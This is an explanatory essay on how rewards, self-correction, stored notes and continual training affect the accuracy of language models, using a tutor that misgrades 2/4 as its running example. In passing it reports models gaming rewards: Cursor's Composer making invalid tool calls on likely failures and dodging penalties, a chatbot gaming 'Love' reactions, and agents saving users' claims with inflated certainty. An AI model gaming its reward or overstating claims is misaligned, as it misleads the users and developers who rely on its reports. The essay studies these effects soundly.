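In *Spurious Rewards*, published in June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. One reward was decided by a coin toss for each answer. Another went only to answers that matched an incorrect answer key. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
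|---|---|
| The right answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

The model's high score after training with coin-toss rewards doesn't alone show that it had learned a lot of mathematics. The same random and wrong rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

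Part of the gain is explained by how the Qwen model already answered before this training. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run any. Those answers were right 61% of the time, and the others 28%. After training with random rewards, the share with code reached almost 96%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy from 49% to about 59%, nearly half of the gain. The researchers also got a 15-point gain without any training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The same opening more than halved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, which didn't usually reason in code.

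Random rewards tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Shao and colleagues trace this to clipping, the part of GRPO that caps how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability. Suppose the cap is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can never rise by 20%, because that would take it above 100%, so its upward pushes are never cut short, but its downward pushes are cut short once it falls below 72%. For a token at 2%, the cap applies in both directions. When the researchers turned clipping off, accuracy no longer rose reliably but went up or down by chance from run to run.

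Other researchers doubt that this explanation is complete. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two rival explanations. The first is contamination, meaning that test problems were already in the pretraining text. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards brought stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledged possible contamination because the training and test problems in MATH are so similar.

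The second rival explanation is that strong models improve with random rewards whatever their family, and that clipping has too small an effect to matter. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the prompt matters too. It trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. The instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

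Rewarding correct answers still had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

The warning also applies to the experiment on wrong attempts. Zhu and colleagues used the same Qwen model and the MATH problems, and their gain of 3.9 points on AIME 2025 falls within the range that Shao and colleagues obtained without correct rewards. Penalties for wrong answers may well have taught the model something. To measure how much, the researchers would have needed a second copy of the model, given the same number of penalties at random, and a model from another family.

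### Where accuracy stands in late 2026

The models in these experiments are small, and the best commercial models are now far more accurate. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest standard tier, was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved. Epoch revised the tier between those dates, but that can hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

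A score that high leaves little room to compare newer models. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a harder test that Epoch has since introduced. It consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Unlike on the older tests, a model can't have memorised the solutions, because nobody had found them, and it can't get credit for a lucky final answer.

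The scores can't show whether checkable rewards caused this progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend). A company may change a model's size, pretraining text, rewards and how long it reasons before answering from one generation to the next. If all of these change at once, the difference between two scores measures their combined effect.

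Progress also differs between mathematics and software engineering, and the type of reward doesn't explain why, since programs can check answers in both fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, at its release, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on Epoch's index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

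To measure how much reinforcement learning contributes, researchers would need to compare two copies of the same pretrained model, one with this training and one without, on new problems with the same limit on reasoning. They can do this with Qwen and Llama because anyone can download the pretrained versions. Only OpenAI could run the comparison for GPT-6 Astra, including the 256 attempts per problem that would show whether the model could already find the solutions before reinforcement learning.

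## Correcting a mistake in conversation, and keeping the correction

Suppose a student answers 1/4 + 1/4 with 2/4, and a tutor model marks it wrong because the expected answer was 0.5. The teacher types that 2/4 equals 0.5, and the model changes the mark. Whether other students benefit depends on what happens to the teacher's message afterwards.

Mistakes like this do occur. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2025), a language model misjudged 6.3% of the answers it compared with reference solutions, sometimes because one had 2/4 and the other had 0.5. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), 7% of AI feedback messages on statistics exams contained an error, and 30 of those 167 messages went to students who had answered correctly. Missing information is a common cause. The tool in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) found fault with some correct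 model solutions, mostly because it lacked information about which assumptions the course allowed.

### Reviewing an answer without help

The teacher tells the model that its marking was wrong and why. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed how much it matters to be told that an answer is wrong. They had models answer a question, then review the answer and try again for up to two rounds. In one version, a program stopped the process as soon as the answer matched the key. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer.

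| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed with the key | Reviewed without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school word problems | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school word problems | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Using the answer key stops the model from changing right answers, but it also gives the model extra guesses. The common-sense questions have five options, so two random guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers and raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88%. Most of its gain there could therefore have come from guessing. On the word problems, without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge their own reasoning.

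### SCoRe: rewarding a real revision

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train that judgement. In their method, SCoRe, a model solves a problem and is then told that its solution might contain an error. The wording is the same whether or not the solution contains one.

The obvious reward is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When Kumar and colleagues used this reward, both answers improved, but the second improved no more than the first. A model that solves 50% of problems at first and 64% after revising earns the same reward as one that solves 64% straight away and repeats its answers. A model that drifts towards repeating its answers also produces fewer and fewer revisions, so training has few left to reinforce.

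After training to imitate examples of good corrections, the model got better at fixing the mistakes in those examples, which it had made before the training, but worse at fixing the new mistakes it made afterwards.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer, while a strong penalty for drift keeps the first answers close to those of the starting model. Since the first answers can't improve much, the model has to revise them to earn more. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

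bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. With α = 2, the rewards are:

| First answer → second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second, with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 0 | 3 |
| Right → right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −2 |

A fixed mistake is worth 3 in total and two right answers only 2. If training credited the bonus to the first answer as well, a model could profit from starting with a deliberate mistake. The results in mathematics show no sign of this, because first answers became more accurate. These are the figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems:

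| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before training, the model's score fell by 11.2 points on its second attempt. After training, it rose by 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. The model gained 14.4 of those points by spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 by fixing more wrong ones. SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone, which is useful in a tutor model that students may challenge when it is right. The second attempt raised the score by 2.2 points without the first stage and by 2.6 without the bonus. In programming, however, the model learned to fix more wrong answers, correcting 15.2% of the problems on its second attempt, compared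 with 7.9% before training.

### Newer models

Reasoning models check much of their working before the user sees an answer, which leaves fewer errors for a second review to find. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that additional review methods brought such models limited gains and took a lot of time. Some of the larger gains it reports for other models are hard to interpret. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the average score before any review was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from fixing badly formatted answers.

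Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that the benefit depends on how easily a model can check its answer. One of their tasks, SAT, asks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. Finding one is hard, but checking it is simple. The other tasks in this table are multiple-choice questions, on difficult reasoning in one case and expert knowledge in the other:

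| Model and task | First answer | After review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert knowledge | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

By this measure, the tutor in the example has a good chance of catching its own mistake if the teacher only asks it to check again, because it can test the answer by dividing 2 by 4. It would have a worse chance of catching a mistake in its interpretation of a poem. However, Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with spending the same amount of computation on more first attempts. In the 2023 experiments, taking the most common of three answers raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3.5 on word problems from 76.7% to 82.5% without any review.

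More accurate models aren't necessarily better at correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected theirs at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger model's errors were harder to correct.

A right final answer can also hide a mistake in the working. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning on school word problems. DeepSeek's R1 models still reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases with the error left uncorrected, and corrected it in writing less than 6% of the time. This wouldn't matter to someone who only needs the answer, but a student might learn the error.

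### What the teacher's message adds

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured the value of feedback by planting errors, such as a reversed cause and effect, in good replies. They then asked models to improve the replies with or without a simulated user's comment. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with a comment and 86.3% without one. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. When the comments came from real conversations, Gemini resolved 89% of the problems with them and 70% without them.

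The figures for real conversations are less reliable. An AI judge decided whether each reply had dealt with the problem, and its chance-corrected agreement with a human check was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real comments. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also found that models don't fully incorporate good feedback, but could not establish why. Still, a comment that clearly identifies the problem helps, and weaker models need it more.

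The teacher should therefore write "2/4 equals 0.5, so this is right" and not just "check that again". A model that is open to correction can also accept a wrong correction, as research on sycophancy found.

### The next conversation

Without a stored note or retraining, the correction is lost by the time another student answers 2/4 the next day. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) calls such corrections "episodic".

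*Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 general-knowledge questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice in a row. Repeating the question had fixed only three of the errors by the tenth turn, and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording, but only within that conversation.

Other errors occur at random. If the tutor wrongly rejects 2/4 in 30% of conversations, it will accept 2/4 in the next conversation 70% of the time, whether or not the teacher corrected it. A teacher who checks once and sees 2/4 accepted may well conclude, wrongly, that the model has learned.

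### A stored note

*Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) describes a simple memory feature in a tool that summarises academic papers. When a user corrects a sentence, the tool stores the new wording and its source, and every later prompt for that workspace includes an instruction to use that wording.

The wording of a note determines which answers it covers. "Accept 2/4" covers one answer and would be wrong for a question that asks for the simplest form, while "Accept equal values unless the question asks for a particular form" also covers 3/6 and 50%. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that a model could recover from an error in a later session if its memory kept the source material needed to work out the answer again. With that material, it recovered in nearly all arithmetic cases and 76% to 82% of logic cases, even when the correction was vague. Without it, recovery stayed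 at its lowest level.

Some memory systems lose these details. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested two personal agents, which are assistants that keep notes about their users. After the user revised a value, one agent still held the old value in 27% to 47% of cases. When the other agent stored a proposal, it kept the proposal's limits, such as when the proposal applied, in only 4% to 11% of cases.

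A note can also preserve a mistake. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models with users who made questionable claims in one chat and asked neutral questions in a new one. The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable, but the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when comparing runs of the same task. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more certainty than the user had expressed.

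Newer models do much better in these tests. On one of the two agent systems, the overall failure rate was 70.8% with GPT-5.5 and 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. But among the latest models, failures were still 2.4 times as common when the agent had saved the claim.

Mao and colleagues also compared ways to undo the damage in one model, MiniMax-M3. When the user took back the claim in conversation, failures on the same system fell from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to edit or delete its note reduced them to 30.3%, and telling it to treat all notes as unverified reduced them to 27.8%. But about three-quarters of the saved claims remained after two requests to edit the notes, so a teacher who corrects a tutor with a memory should read its notes. The tasks concerned preferences and social judgements, so the rates may differ for fractions.

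### Retraining on the correction

Retraining could bring the correction to every student, but developers retrain most products only occasionally, if at all. *Position* (2026), which argues for continual training, observes that systems trained by reinforcement learning typically stop learning once people start using them.

A developer might log the exchange about 2/4 and add it to the next round of training. If the model imitates the whole transcript, it also learns to produce the wrong mark it gave first. The developer would do better to pair the student's original answer with the right mark, or to generate many similar answers and reward the model whenever its mark matches the key. The second approach can teach the general rule, because the model also has to mark answers like 3/6, 0.50 and 5/8.

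The developer also has to decide which corrections apply to everyone. In the real conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used, a language model classified only 47.9% of users' critical comments as ones that should affect future replies to other people. The rest were personal, such as a request for a vegan recipe. A teacher's demand for simplest form in one class also belongs in this group.

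An AI judge may throw out useful corrections at this stage. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that in real conversations where Gemini 3 Flash had solved the user's problem only when it saw the comment, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the solved version just 34% of the time. Agreement with humans was low on these data, so the exact figure is doubtful, but even with planted errors the judge chose correctly only 54.6% of the time. A program that kept only the revisions the judge preferred would lose many of the corrections the model most needed.

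*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that training on users' written comments improved models on reasoning and other tasks. It used a fixed collection of conversations, though, and left continual updates from a live product to future work.

### Products that keep training on their users

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, does run such a loop. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, it collects users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, turns them into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the updated model for serious losses of ability. It can release a new version every five hours. In a comparative test with real users, the trained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and replies came 10.3% faster.

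Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files, so the model began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. A tutor model rewarded for marks that nobody disputes could similarly learn to ask "what do you think?" whenever a mark was uncertain.

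Other companies have measured even less that bears on accuracy:

- The Chinese phone maker OPPO updates a model daily from users' behaviour, according to *InitGen* (2026). The model suggests questions when someone opens the phone's assistant, and OPPO measures how often people click on them.
- *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions. A moderate version received 9.7% more of them and an aggressive one 28% more. The most visible change was a bubblier tone, and the aggressive version also learned to game the reward.
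- *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group. It measured active minutes and users' behaviour in conversation.

None of these reports shows whether the model's answers became more accurate. Cursor's comes closest, because programmers usually delete edits that don't work, and Cursor also checks new versions on coding tests. Students are less likely to notice a wrong mark.

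*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) compared the autumn 2024 and autumn 2025 versions of a programming tutor. The newer version revealed fewer answers, but its feedback was slightly less actionable. The comparison measured teaching quality and didn't test whether the tutor learns from corrections.

### Forgetting

A model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that corrects its mistakes with fractions can make it worse at something else. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. They measure it by training a model on a new task and then repeating tests of its older abilities.

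Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than imitation. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared dozens of models trained each way and found that those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities for the same gain on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had drifted from its starting point. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) attribute the advantage to training on the model's own replies rather than to the KL penalty.

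The size of the advantage is in dispute. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than earlier research reported if developers choose its settings to protect old abilities as well as improve new ones. This fits the doubt about TutorRL's comparison, which used a much higher learning rate for imitation.

Some of what looks like forgetting may be reversible. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites research that found fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt, without erasing its ability to do the original task.

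Developers can also combine weight updates with stored notes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can improve how a model uses its stored experience. Facts that change often, such as one teacher's marking rules, could then stay in notes that are easy to edit.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

A school rarely knows whether its corrections were part of an update, so it has to compare the model's answers before and after the update. Such comparisons can easily mislead, as a well-known dispute shows.

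In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 to think step by step and say whether various numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to four because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step and just answered yes or no. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

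The paper's first version tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this made a change of habit look like a loss of ability. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The March version therefore scored well on a test of primes alone and the June version scored badly, though neither was really checking the numbers.

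The 84.0% and 51.1% figures come from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites, so the criticism doesn't explain the whole decline. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, while about 95% of randomly chosen composites in that range have such a factor. The March version could classify a number ending in 5 as composite, but seems to have defaulted to "prime" when no small factor was obvious.

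The June version therefore gave worse answers to this prompt, and a student using it would have been worse off. A different prompt might have brought back the working, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. The first version of the paper also counted a program as a failure if GPT-4 had put extra text around the code, without checking whether the code was correct, a mistake much like rejecting 2/4 because the key has 0.5.

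### A test a school could run

A school can find out whether its tutor has become better at marking equivalent answers with about 200 short problems and a spreadsheet:

1. Write new problems of the same type, each with a student's answer. Half of the answers should be right but in an unexpected form, and half should be wrong. Otherwise, a tutor that accepts everything would get full marks.
2. Record the tutor's mark for each answer before the update, using a new conversation every time, the same instructions and no stored notes. Don't tell the tutor the right marks.
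3. Repeat this after the update with the same problems and instructions.
4. Have a person or a simple program compare both sets of marks with the key.
5. Count how many marks changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

Suppose the tutor marks 170 answers correctly before the update and 180 after it, having corrected 15 of its earlier mistakes and made 5 new ones. McNemar's test, which Stav and colleagues also used, gives about a 4% chance of a split at least this uneven if the update made no difference. With 8 mistakes corrected and 4 new ones, the chance is about 39%, so that result would be weak evidence that the update helped.

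Running the old version twice helps, because some marks will change by chance even without an update. The school should also include problems on other topics, in case the update has made the model worse at those, and a few problems written after the update, in case the developer has trained on the original problems.

An improvement wouldn't prove that the teacher's correction caused it. The school can test a stored note's effect more directly by giving the same version of the tutor the same problems with and without the note.
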